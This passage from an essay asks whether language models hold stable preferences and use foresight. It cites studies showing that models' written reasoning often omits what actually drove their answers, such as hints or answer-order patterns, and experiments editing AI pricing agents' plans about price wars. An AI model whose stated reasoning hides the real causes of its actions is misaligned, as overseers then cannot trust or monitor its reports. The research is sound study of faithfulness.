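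Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned the comparison of lives in "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025). They reported that the model's apparent ranking of countries depended on forcing it to choose, and that it mostly chose a neutral answer when they offered one. They also found that other measured attitudes of language models shifted with small changes in how they asked the question. A model's answers can therefore be consistent within one question format without reflecting preferences that hold across formats.

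Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi add that when language models appear irrational, it is often because researchers judge them by a standard that differs from the goal of their training. Training may also explain why a model appears rational. A model trained to continue human writing, and then to please its users, may give consistent answers because people write and approve of consistent answers.

Consistency alone does not show that a model foresees or chooses anything, since the water tank is consistent too. Mazeika and colleagues also found that probes could predict the fitted scores from the numbers inside a model, but this means only that the model contains the information. To show that the scores drive the model's choices, researchers would have to change the scores and see whether the choices change, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player's plans.

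### Written reasoning

Current reasoning models often write out what each option would lead to before they act. If this writing determines what they do, we can see them use foresight just by reading it. But the experiments with switched photographs showed that people can sincerely give reasons for choices they never made. Language models learn from what people write, so their stated reasons may also differ from what determines their actions.

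In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. They wrote plausible reasons for their answers but almost never mentioned the pattern.

Models trained to reason at length also often fail to mention what influenced their answers. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor had suggested a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Their successors may do better or worse.

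These experiments show that a model's written reasoning can leave out a cause of its answer, but the writing can still affect the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it. This often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely on others, where the model could apparently reach the answer without writing anything down.

Fish and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their sellers. They returned to an early period of a market, replaced the seller's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and had it set a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than they had originally been. When they inserted sentences about undercutting, prices were 0.038 lower. They erased the notes in both cases, so the erasure cannot explain both results. What a seller writes in its plans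 therefore affects what it charges, though by only a few per cent of the monopoly mark-up.

This is good evidence that the text influences the choice, but weaker evidence of foresight. One of the inserted sentences included the advice to "avoid drastic price drops", which a seller could follow without expecting a price war. Sentences about price wars were also rare in the original markets, at 239 of the 88,419 in the sellers' plans.

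A better test would insert a forecast without advice, such as "our competitor never responds to price cuts". A seller that keeps prices high because it predicts retaliation should then lower them, but it would have to work that out for itself, as the rats did when they learned that their pellets were unpleasant.
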